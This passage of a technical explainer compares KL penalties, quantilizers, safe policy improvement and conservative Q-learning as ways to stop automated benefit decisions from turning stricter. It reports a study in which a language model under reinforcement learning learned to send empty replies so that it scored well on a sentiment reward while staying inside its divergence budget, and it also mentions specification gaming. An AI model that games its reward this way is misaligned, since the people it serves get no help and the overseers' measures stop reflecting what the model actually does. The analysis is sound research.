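The objective above uses reverse KL, which averages over the new policy's actions, whereas forward KL, written KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's actions. The two are close for small changes in policy but very different when one policy never takes an action that the other sometimes takes.

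| Approval probability, reference → new | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 80% | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 90% → 100% | 0.105 | Infinite |
| 10% → 0% | 0.105 | Infinite |
| 100% → 90% | Infinite | 0.105 |
| 0% → 10% | Infinite | 0.105 |

If the reference never denies a certain kind of case, any chance that the system denies it makes reverse KL infinite. The optimal policy then never denies it either, because it multiplies the reference's probability of denial, which is zero, by an exponential. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prefer reverse KL to total variation distance for this reason in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). For a yes-or-no decision, total variation distance is the size of the change in the approval probability, so a limit of 0.1 would let the system deny 10% of cases that the reference always approves.

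This blocks new strictness, as the agency wants, but it blocks new leniency just as strongly. If the reference never approves a certain kind of case, the new system can't start approving it. When the reference is a set of written rules, which always give the same answer to the same case, reverse KL is finite only if the new system copies every decision. In the 1,000-request example, it would rule out both the 20 new denials and the 50 new approvals.

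Reverse KL also gives little protection to applicants whom the reference rarely approves. If the new system denies all applicants whom the reference approves 10% of the time, the penalty is only 0.105 nats. Forward KL makes this penalty infinite, but it also prevents the new system from approving everyone in a group whose members the reference sometimes denies.

Forward KL is worse than reverse KL at protecting people whom the reference nearly always approves. In the first example, where the reference approves 90% of the time and β is 0.5, the optimal approval rate is 41% under forward KL and 55% under reverse KL. If the reference approves 99.9% of the time, the optimal rate is 50% under forward KL and 99.3% under reverse KL.

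Developers may not know which of the two they are using. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined how software for training language models implements the penalty. The software cannot compute KL over all possible texts, so it estimates KL from samples. It can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. These choices affect which way each training step moves the model, even when every estimate of KL is correct on average.

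Shah and colleagues tested two common estimators, K1 and K3, in both positions, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learning mathematics:

| Estimator and position | Effect on training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1, in the reward | Penalises reverse KL as intended | Stable |
| K1, in the loss | No penalty on average, only added noise | Often unstable |
| K3, in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
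| K3, in the loss | Acts like forward KL on each token (a word or part of one) | Stable |

GRPO, a popular training method, uses K3 in the loss. An agency could adopt this version expecting reverse KL to protect applicants who were nearly certain of approval, and get the 50% outcome instead. K1 in the reward also gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model did 6% better on mathematics and 19% better on science questions outside its training.

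### A cap on denials only

The agency can get a one-sided limit by capping the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of denial. With n(x) and r(x) again standing for the new system's and the reference's probabilities of approval, the cap is

1 − n(x) ≤ c × (1 − r(x)) for every x.

With c = 2, the new system may deny a file up to 20% of the time if the reference denies it 10% of the time. With c = 1, the inequality rearranges to n(x) ≥ r(x), which is the per-case bound. No value of c limits approvals. If the reference never denies a file, the right-hand side is zero, so the new system can't deny it either. For written rules, any finite cap is therefore equivalent to the per-case bound.

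The agency can combine the cap with a KL penalty that it wants for other reasons, such as keeping letters readable. On each approve-or-deny case, the best policy under a cap of 1 approves with the larger of the reference's approval probability and the KL optimum. In the example, the KL optimum is 55% and the reference's probability is 90%, so the policy approves with probability 90%. If the reward favoured approval by 1, the KL optimum would be about 98.5% and the cap would change nothing.

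A developer can also build a cap of 1 into the model, by having it output a number s(x) between 0 and 1 and setting

n(x) = r(x) + (1 − r(x)) × s(x).

Whatever the model learns, n(x) can't fall below r(x). Like the run-time guard, this needs the reference's probability for every new file.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar cap on every action at once. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions a reference might take by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top share q of the reference's distribution, such as the top 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference.

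The cap guarantees a limit on expected harm. If no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, and no action's harm is negative, the expected harm can't exceed 10 times the reference policy's. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the stated goal.

By the same reasoning, a cap of 1 for denials keeps their expected harm at or below the reference policy's, however much a denial harms each household. A KL penalty does not guarantee this, because it can allow a rare action to become thousands of times as likely.

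A quantilizer is a poor way to enforce the bound. If the reference denies 10% of the time and the stated goal favours denial, the top 10% of the distribution is all denials, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always denies. With q = 0.5 it denies 20% of the time. Only q = 1 prevents extra denials, but it reproduces the reference exactly, because no outcome can become more likely and so none can become less likely. Capping only denials at their reference probability avoids this, because approvals can still become more likely.

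The extra strictness allowed by a cap above 1 also compounds over repeated decisions. Suppose a household must renew its benefit every year for five years, and the reference approves each renewal with probability 0.9. The household has a 59% chance of keeping its benefit for all five years. A new system that doubles the chance of denial, as a cap of 2 allows, reduces this to 33%. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, and this is one way that can happen.

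Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better than a system that maximised the stated score in all three games, but clearly better than plain imitation of human players in only one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of limiting how strongly a system optimises, because this reduces performance across everything the system does. The objection applies less to a cap on denials, which reduces performance only on cases where a stricter decision would have been better.

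### Errors in the reward

A KL penalty can also fail at its intended purpose of limiting the damage from a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with KL arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the reference.

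Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's outputs receives a mistaken reward of 1 million. This adds 1 to the reference's average reward. A new policy that produces this output one time in a thousand gets 1,000 from it on average. The output is now 1,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats because the policy still behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could get at most 10 from this output on average.

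The same arithmetic applies across applicants. If the reward greatly overstates the value of denial for one file in 1,000, a system can deny all those files and add about 0.002 nats to the average KL divergence. A larger error in the reward makes these denials appear more valuable without increasing the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets usefulness grow without limit. They doubt that the error is independent in practice.

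The researchers tested two real reward models to see which kind of error they make. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and found mostly bell-shaped distributions, though one result on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so they found no way to exploit an error in these models while keeping the divergence small.

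A bounded reward rules out the extreme result. The housing agency's reward is bounded because a wrong approval costs 2,000 and a wrong denial costs 6,000. The agency would still see the ordinary violations calculated above, since those occur even when the reward is exactly right.

### A model of human judgement as the reference

If the reference is the judgement of experienced caseworkers, an agency might train a model to imitate them and use a KL penalty to keep the automated decision-maker close to that model. Cohen and colleagues show that a system can stay close to the imitator and still end up far from what the caseworkers would do.

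Suppose the caseworkers never deny a certain kind of request, but the imitator gives denial a 1% chance because it was trained on too few examples to rule denial out. The imitator is only 0.01 nats from the caseworkers in forward KL, the usual measure of imitation. The penalty uses reverse KL, and by that measure a new system that copies the imitator is at zero from the imitator but infinitely far from the caseworkers. With the reward and β of the first example, a penalty toward the imitator lets denials rise from 1% to about 7%. A cap on denials doesn't solve this either, because with c = 1 it still allows the imitator's 1%.

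The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that keeps every possible explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to simpler ones. Under one of these explanations, the people it imitates will behave very differently after some event that has never happened. The data can't rule this out, so the imitator has to give it some weight, and a system trained to maximise reward can exploit that weight while incurring only a limited KL penalty. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. For the agency, the first applications under a new housing scheme could be such an event.

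Real models are far from this ideal, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They used Mixtral, an open language model, to play both a teacher and a student in a conversation, and trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They built the teacher so that its total KL from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, rather than adding a KL penalty to the reward.

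When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the scoring software rated as neutral, so silence was a safe way to avoid negative replies. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it used almost none, because a model assigns a high probability to an empty reply after several others. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less often. For a student who wants help, an empty reply is as unfavourable as a refusal.

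When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. A 10-nat budget roughly allows behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though KL per token was lower. Developers who report KL per token can therefore miss a change that affects most of a conversation.

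Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the people that still fits the data reasonably well. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true model is among those that fit, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict a requirement as staying close to the people themselves.

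An agency needs this caution only for denials. It could cap the new system's chance of denying a file at the lowest chance given by any plausible model of its caseworkers, and send the remaining doubtful files to a caseworker. Nobody yet knows how to compute the full version of this cap for large models. As a rough substitute, the agency could train several models to imitate its caseworkers and use the most lenient prediction for each file, but all the models may share the same mistake.

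### Penalties in language-model training

Experiments on language models mostly measure lost skills rather than refusals, but they test the same claim, that a KL penalty preserves what the reference did well. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its score on unseen competition problems was about to decline. They then continued training with that best version as the reference, using four values of β. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a value of 1 prevented both decline and improvement.

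Raising β reduced reverse KL sharply, but forward KL stayed much larger. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped using many of the reference's good solutions. Reverse KL hardly penalises this loss, just as it is only 0.105 nats when the applicants lose their 10% chance of approval. To address this, the researchers add a correct answer from the reference to every group of training examples and change the training objective to match. The score on the competition problems rose from 37% to 43%.

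The β of 0.001 matters because the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used it. At the optimum for that value, a reward favouring denial by 0.01 would cut approval from 90% to 0.04%. Training normally stops long before the optimum, so the real effect would be smaller, but a penalty this light offers very little protection.

The 2026 paper on capability retention compared several penalties by training three small Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general conversation. Its own method, CoKL, applies forward KL only to the relative probabilities of different correct answers. The table shows how much mathematical skill the models kept after the second stage. A score of 100 means the model kept all of it, and 0 means it kept no more than a model trained without a penalty.

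| Model size (parameters) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 | 75 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 | 46 |

With reverse KL, the largest model forgot far more than with no penalty. Forward KL did better at every size, but the largest model still forgot more than half as much as it did with no penalty.

The researchers also tried adding to CoKL a one-sided penalty that applied only when the new model gave fewer correct answers than the reference. The penalty didn't reliably preserve more mathematical ability, and it slightly lowered the conversation scores. This is weak evidence against one-sided penalties for approvals, because the researchers compared totals over a batch of questions, so extra correct answers on some questions could cancel out losses on others, as under the average bound.

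Many newer training methods don't use a fixed reference. Zhang's method penalises distance from whichever recent version of the model generated the training data, which keeps training stable and avoids running a separate reference model. It can't preserve a particular level of leniency, because the reference changes with the model. Suppose the reward for denial is 1 higher than the reward for approval, β is 5, and each round of training reaches its optimum before the result becomes the next reference. Approval falls from 90% to 88% in the first round, and the KL divergence in any round is at most about 0.005 nats. After ten rounds approval is 55%, the same as after a single round with β at 0.5.

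## Does safe policy improvement stop a system from becoming stricter?

Safe policy improvement does not stop a system from becoming stricter. It replaces a baseline policy only when data show, with high probability, that the new policy earns about as much reward on average, or more. Unlike a KL penalty, it sets a minimum, but that minimum applies to average reward rather than approvals, so a new policy can deny more people and still qualify. SPIBB, a widely used method, leaves many approvals in place, and a small change to it would produce the per-case bound.

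### The guarantee

For an agency that makes one decision per file, a policy's expected return is its average reward per file. Writing V for expected return, the guarantee is

Pr(V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The agency chooses ζ (zeta), the loss it will accept, and δ (delta), the risk of a larger loss. If it counts the loss from each error as negative reward and sets ζ at 10 and δ at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the new policy loses no more than 10 per file compared with the old one. The other 5% allows for unlucky samples that make a bad policy look good. Because ζ allows some loss, the new policy need not be an improvement, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

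Approvals affect this guarantee only through the reward, and the agency decides what to reward.

### Estimating return from old decisions

The agency needs to estimate the new policy's return before anyone uses it, from decisions that the baseline made. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The basic technique, importance weighting, multiplies each logged reward by

new policy's probability of the logged decision / baseline's probability of it,

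and then takes the average. Decisions that the new policy would make more often count for more.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 doubtful files of one kind. The baseline approved each with probability 0.8, and the new policy would approve each with probability 0.7. Agencies often never learn the outcomes of denials, but assume that an audit has established who was eligible in every case. The agency counts a wrong approval as a loss of 2,000. A wrongly refused household loses 6,000, but the agency counts only 500 of that, like the payer in the earlier example.

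| Logged decision | Files | Errors | Cost under the baseline | Weight | Estimated cost under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 800 | 320 | 640,000 | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 | 560,000 |
| Deny | 200 | 120 | 60,000 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 90,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 700,000 | | 650,000 |

The estimated cost falls from 700 to 650 per file, so measured return rises by 50. Yet the new policy approves about 700 of these requests, compared with 800 under the baseline.

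Correcting the costs can rule out a particular stricter policy, but it doesn't prevent violations in general. If the agency counts the full 6,000 for a wrong denial, the cost rises from 1,360 to 1,640 per file and the new policy no longer qualifies. But in the earlier 1,000-request example, suppose all 50 newly approved households and all 20 newly denied ones are eligible. The new approvals save 300,000 and the new denials cost 120,000, so return rises by 180 per request even though 20 eligible households lose their benefit.

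The agency could also put strictness into the reward. With a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 for each denial, the guarantee becomes the average bound, loosened by ζ. With a reward of −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, the baseline earns 0, so the guarantee limits the violation rate to ζ. At a ζ of 0.01, that still allows 10 violations per 1,000 requests. No policy can score higher than the baseline under this second reward, so the agency would have to use it as a second condition alongside its ordinary reward.

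### Testing a policy before it replaces the baseline

An estimate of 50 might be due to chance. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015, deals with this by splitting the log in two. The agency trains a candidate policy on one part and uses the other part only to test it. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement from the test part, which the true improvement exceeds with probability of about 1 − δ. It adopts the candidate if the bound is above zero and otherwise keeps the baseline.

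Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a simple version of the bound in *Policy Learning with Abstention*:

estimated improvement − z × (standard deviation / √number of test files),

where z is 1.645 for a single test at 95% confidence. In the example, the improvement per file has a standard deviation of about 158. If all 1,000 files are test files, the bound is 50 − 8 = 42, and the stricter policy replaces the baseline. With only 25 test files in the same proportions, the bound is 50 − 52 = −2, and the agency keeps the baseline. A small sample protects applicants here, but only because the agency can't yet show that denying them pays.

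Importance weighting works only if the baseline had some chance of making either decision. If written rules always approve a certain kind of file, the log contains no denials for those files, and calculating the weight for a denial would require dividing by zero. The agency then can't estimate how well a stricter policy would perform on those files without extra assumptions or data from elsewhere.

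Weights also multiply over repeated decisions. A weight of 1.5 for one denial becomes 7.6 for five in a row and more than 3,000 for twenty, so a few unusual histories can dominate the average. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compared its own lower bound with one from Thomas and colleagues on a task with many steps. The older bound stayed close to zero at every sample size, and according to the paper, making it tight could take up to 10 million recorded histories. A test this demanding will nearly always leave the baseline in place, which keeps the system from becoming either stricter or more lenient.

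### SPIBB: change only what the data cover

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method, SPIBB, that limits where training may depart from the baseline instead of testing a finished policy. It works with state-action pairs, which for the agency means a kind of file together with a decision.

1. Count how often each pair occurs in the log.
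2. Mark as uncertain every pair with a count below a threshold N.
3. For uncertain pairs, copy the baseline's probability.
4. For each kind of file, give all the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded decision has the highest estimated return.
5. Where decisions affect later ones, recalculate the estimates under the new policy and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 doubtful files, 800 were approved and 200 denied. Approvals cost an average of 800 each and denials 300. If N is 100, both pairs are well recorded, so SPIBB moves all the probability to denial, and the approval rate drops from 80% to zero. If N is 250, denial is an uncertain pair, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 20%, and the other 80% can only go to approval. Whether these applicants lose all their approvals or none therefore depends on N, a threshold the agency chose for statistical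 reasons.

When there are two possible decisions, SPIBB copies the baseline exactly unless the log contains enough examples of both. This protects small groups that an average KL penalty can miss, provided the agency's categories keep those groups separate. The protection ends once the log contains enough of a group's files.

SPIBB also copies the baseline wherever the baseline always gives the same answer and the log contains only the baseline's decisions, because the opposite decision has a count of zero and keeps its probability of zero. If an agency's staff followed the written rules exactly, SPIBB therefore creates no new denials, but also no new approvals. If the staff departed from the rules, their extra denials may be numerous enough to count as well recorded, and SPIBB can turn them into a general practice.

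The protection is weaker when there are three possible decisions instead of two. Suppose the baseline grants the full benefit 70% of the time, a reduced one 25% of the time and nothing 5% of the time, and only refusals are rare in the log. SPIBB keeps refusals at 5%, but if the reduced benefit scores better than the full one, it grants the reduced benefit the other 95% of the time, so most households receive less than they would under the baseline.

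### A softer limit

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, because one more record can free a decision completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replaced it with a sliding limit in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. For every kind of file x, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the possible decisions a, π_b is the baseline, and e(x, a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the pair's count. A change to a poorly recorded decision uses up more of the budget ε than the same change to a well-recorded one.

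For the 1,000 files, one of the paper's formulas gives errors of about 0.105 for approval and 0.209 for denial at a δ of 0.05. A budget of 0.031 lets approval fall from 80% to 70% or rise to 90%. With four times as many records, the errors halve, and the same budget allows anything from 60% to 100%. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it treats both directions equally. The limit therefore has the same defect as a cap on KL: more data allows as much extra strictness as extra leniency.

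One of the paper's guarantees comes closer than the original to covering each case. If the new policy looks at least as good as the baseline in every state according to the data, then with high probability its true return is at most a fixed amount below the baseline's in every state, not just on average. That would stop the agency from offsetting losses on one kind of file with gains on another. The guarantee still allows any denial that raises measured return within a kind of file.

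### How well the methods protect return

Judged by their own goals, these methods work well in simulations. Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 random datasets from a 25-square grid in which moves sometimes don't go as intended. Ordinary offline training improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline had tried some moves only once or twice. In its worst 1% of runs, SPIBB still did at least as well as the baseline on average, except for a slight shortfall with low thresholds and very small datasets.

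Nadjahi and colleagues report that in a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 recorded steps, a standard neural-network method (DQN) averaged 0.22, which was worse than the baseline. Its worst tenth of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. With well-chosen settings, the worst tenth of runs under SPIBB and its softer version both beat the baseline's overall average.

These results come more from good practical choices than from the proof. Under the 2017 paper's formula, guaranteeing with 95% confidence a loss of no more than 0.1 on the grid would take roughly 8 million records of every pair. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20 records. An agency that sets its threshold the same way gets a method that has done well in tests, but the limit it can prove on its loss may be far too large to be useful.

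Later work has reduced the data needed. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool records from different state-action pairs when they know that the same probabilities govern them, for example when a robot's wheel slips equally often in every room. They also remove actions that no optimal policy would take. Each technique cut the data needed by about a hundredfold on some benchmarks.

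Pooling also made the bad runs worse, because a wrong estimate then affects many pairs. All the losses stayed within the permitted limit ζ, but in a taxi-driving benchmark ζ was about 2,895. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, ζ fell from 41 to 19 when the researchers raised the threshold from 200 to 1,000.

If the housing agency assumes that lodgers and other tenants are equally likely to be eligible and pools their files, lodgers no longer count as a rare group. SPIBB may then start denying them on evidence that comes almost entirely from other tenants.

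### Newer methods and what they do to approvals

Galesloot and colleagues argue that SPIBB guarantees nothing about actual safety, since it only compares the new policy's return with that of a baseline assumed to be safe. They add a shield that removes dangerous actions before training. They use the log to work out a range for each probability, calculate the worst-case chance that an action leads to a forbidden state, and remove the action if that chance is too high. They apply the same shield to the baseline.

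The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

The idea applies directly to strictness. An agency with written rules can remove "deny" from the available decisions on every file that the rules approve. The rules specify which denials to remove, so this shield needs no estimated probabilities, and the per-case bound holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The shield does the same job as the run-time guard, but during training instead of afterwards.

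The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* keeps the baseline where the evidence is unclear. It finds the policy that scores best on the training data, along with others that score almost as well, and leaves some of the files where these policies disagree to the baseline. The combined policy must then pass the confidence test described above. The method tries several settings, from few abstentions to many, and makes each test harder to pass to allow for the repeated attempts. With five settings and an overall δ of 0.05, each test uses a δ of 0.01.

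Across more than 2,000 simulated trials, the method replaced the baseline with something worse at most 5% of the time. With about 1,000 records or more, it improved on the baseline more often and by more than the alternatives did, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. Abstention would spare households whose files are hard to judge, but not those that all the high-scoring policies would deny. In the example with the undervalued denials, that could be every household.

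Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to language models in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks one. A larger N gives higher scores, but the answers may get worse if the scoring model makes mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell as N grew, while scores kept rising.

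Importance weighting normally requires the probability of each answer, which companies often don't disclose. The researchers found that an answer's rank can be used instead. When ties are negligible, an answer that scores higher than a share F of the model's other answers has a weight of N × F^(N−1). With N at 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of 3.8, and one that beats half of them gets 0.06.

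Their estimator starts from predicted rewards and uses these weights to correct the prediction errors. In a simulation with N = 256 and deliberately poor predictions, the predictions alone were off by 0.37 and the corrected estimate by 0.003. The safest of their selection rules uses more than one answer only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero.

The paper calls this a no-harm guarantee, but it covers only average reward. Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of requests of a certain kind, and the scoring model always ranks refusals highest. When N is 8, the assistant refuses if any of the eight drafts is a refusal, which happens 57% of the time. If its answers to other requests improve enough, the average reward still rises and the change satisfies the rule.

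Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the approach to systems that keep learning while in use. The theory behind their method, *Deep SPI*, requires each action's new probability to be between 2 − C and C times its current probability, for some C between 1 and 2. In practice, the method only discourages larger changes. It outperformed PPO, a standard training method, across 57 Atari games.

This limit does set a minimum for approvals, but the minimum changes with each update, as the reference does in Zhang's method. If C is 1.1, ten updates could raise denials from 20% of requests to 52%, even as measured return rose each time.

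### Letting probability move only towards approval

Laroche and colleagues also tested a one-sided version of SPIBB, which may lower the probability of an uncertain decision but never raise it. The safety proof no longer holds for this version, because it can abandon a good decision based on little data. Yet in most of the experiments it was even safer than the original and earned more reward.

Under that rule, the system can only become more lenient where denials are rare and only stricter where approvals are rare. To get the per-case bound, the agency has to apply the restriction to denials everywhere, however many records it has, so that probability can move only from denial to approval.

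Adding this restriction to the original SPIBB gives a simple rule for each kind of file:

| Evidence in the log | New policy |
|---|---|
| Too few approvals or too few denials | Copies the baseline |
| Enough of both, and approval has the higher estimated return | Always approves |
| Enough of both, and denial has the higher estimated return | Copies the baseline |

Every row satisfies the per-case bound. Unlike the guarantee on return, this bound holds whatever the data, the reward or the choice of δ. For the 1,000 doubtful files, the rule keeps approval at 80% however little weight the agency gives to a wrong denial. For the bound to hold in individual decisions too, the two policies must again share a random number.

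The agency should also be able to keep SPIBB's guarantee on return. The restricted method chooses from a smaller set of policies, but the set still includes the baseline, and SPIBB's error estimates cover every policy in it. The agency does give up part of the possible gain. By the agency's own figures, denying all 1,000 doubtful files would cut the cost from 700 to 300 per file, while the restricted method leaves it at 700.

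With more than two decisions, the same restriction lets probability move only from a less favourable decision to a more favourable one. In the three-way example, the system could move people from the reduced benefit to the full one, but it could no longer move the 70% who receive the full benefit down to the reduced one.

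## What can be learned safely from records that hide the outcomes of denials?

Records of past decisions usually include the outcomes of approvals but rarely what would have happened if denied applicants had been approved. A system that learns from them can find approvals that went badly but not denials that would have gone well, so the evidence mostly supports becoming stricter. Conservative offline reinforcement learning can make this worse because it lowers the estimated value of whichever decision is rare in the records. Methods that keep the reference policy's decision in doubtful cases are safer, though they still deny more people when the data support doing so.

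### Selective labels

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017 ("label" is the machine learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict). Their main example is bail, where the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing, as in the New York study. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) repeats the bail example.

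Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 60 of those borrowers default. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 6% to 46%.

This gap is a particular problem for a never-stricter bound. If the lender's current rules are the reference, a new system must approve all 600 applicants whose outcomes the lender knows. It can change only the decisions on the other 400, whose outcomes are missing from the records.

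The problem is milder when the missing fact exists regardless of the decision. For example, an agency can audit a sample of refused housing benefit applications to find out which households were eligible. A lender can't use an audit to find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made.

A common shortcut is to train and test a model on approved applicants as if they were the whole population. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research finding that such tests misstate both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms. Repeated retraining can make matters worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only people with a certain trait, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on their outcomes pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the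 new data contain only good outcomes and no one without the trait.

Lenders also use "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, for instance by extrapolating from approved ones. These guesses can be poor. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. One such correction, importance weighting, doesn't help if the lender never approved anyone like the refused applicants.

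De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among experts instead. If several decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method records the missing outcome as bad. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the method treats their refusals as evidence for refusing similar cases.

Disagreement among decision-makers is more useful for finding where leniency is safe. The New York bail study relied on differences between judges, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea into a formal method. But disagreement provides no information about people whom every decision-maker refuses.

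### Conservative Q-learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on logged decisions, without trying new ones. Many of its methods estimate a value Q(x, a) for taking decision a on a file with facts x, then choose the decision with the highest value. If a decision is rare in the log, its estimate rests on little data and may be far too high. An offline system then keeps choosing that decision because it can't correct the estimate by trying the decision and observing the result.

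Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by lowering the estimates. For an agency that makes one decision per file, the loss that their method (CQL) minimises is

½ × average of (Q(x, a) − reward)² + α × average of [ln Σ exp(Q(x, b)) − Q(x, a)].

Here a is the logged decision, the sum runs over every decision b, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The squared term fits Q to the rewards in the log. The logarithm is a smoothed version of the highest value on the file, so minimising it lowers the value of whichever decision looks best. Subtracting Q(x, a) pushes the values of logged decisions back up. When decisions have later consequences, the reward in the squared term also includes the estimated value of what follows.

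Write β(a) for the share of a group's files on which the log contains decision a, and s(a) for exp(Q(a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all decisions. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(a) = reward(a) − α × (s(a) / β(a) − 1).

The method subtracts more from the value of a decision that is rarer in the log, because its β(a) is smaller. A very common decision can end up with a value above its true reward. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This protection against overconfidence is why the method is called "conservative".

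### When the rare decision is approval

Suppose the reference approves only 5% of a group, and approving is truly worth 1 per file while denying is worth 0. Solving the formula for several values of α gives

| α | Estimated value of approving | Estimated value of denying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 0.2 | −0.37 | 0.07 | Deny |
| 1 | −1.44 | 0.13 | Deny |

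Once α passes about 0.106, a system that takes the higher-valued decision switches to denying the whole group, including the 5% whom the reference would have approved. It also does worse than the reference by its own measure. It earns nothing per file, while the reference earned 0.05 and approving everyone would have earned 1.

More data doesn't fix this if α stays the same. The formula uses the share of approvals, not their number, so 50,000 approvals in a million files have the same effect as 50 in a thousand. In theory the agency can lower α as records accumulate, because Kumar and colleagues' guarantee then holds with less pessimism, but in practice someone has to choose its value.

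The denials also depend on how the system turns values into decisions. If it sampled each decision with probabilities s(a), it would still approve 17% of the group at α = 1, more than the reference does.

Pessimism has the opposite effect for groups that the reference usually approves. At 95% approval, denial has to be worth about 9.5 × α more than approval before the method chooses it. Conservative Q-learning therefore favours whichever decision is more common in the log. This protects people in groups that the reference usually approved, but it can take away the few approvals in groups that it usually denied.

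If nobody in a group was ever approved, the log has no reward for approval, so the squared term does not constrain approval's value. The penalty then lowers that value without limit, and the method repeats the past denials. Likewise, it repeats approvals for groups with no denials in the log. If staff followed written rules exactly, CQL should therefore copy every decision, much as SPIBB does.

An agency could rule out the new denials by letting probability move only from denial to approval, as in the restricted version of SPIBB. The system would then keep approving 5% of the group, but it still wouldn't learn that it should approve the rest.

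### How CQL compares with newer methods

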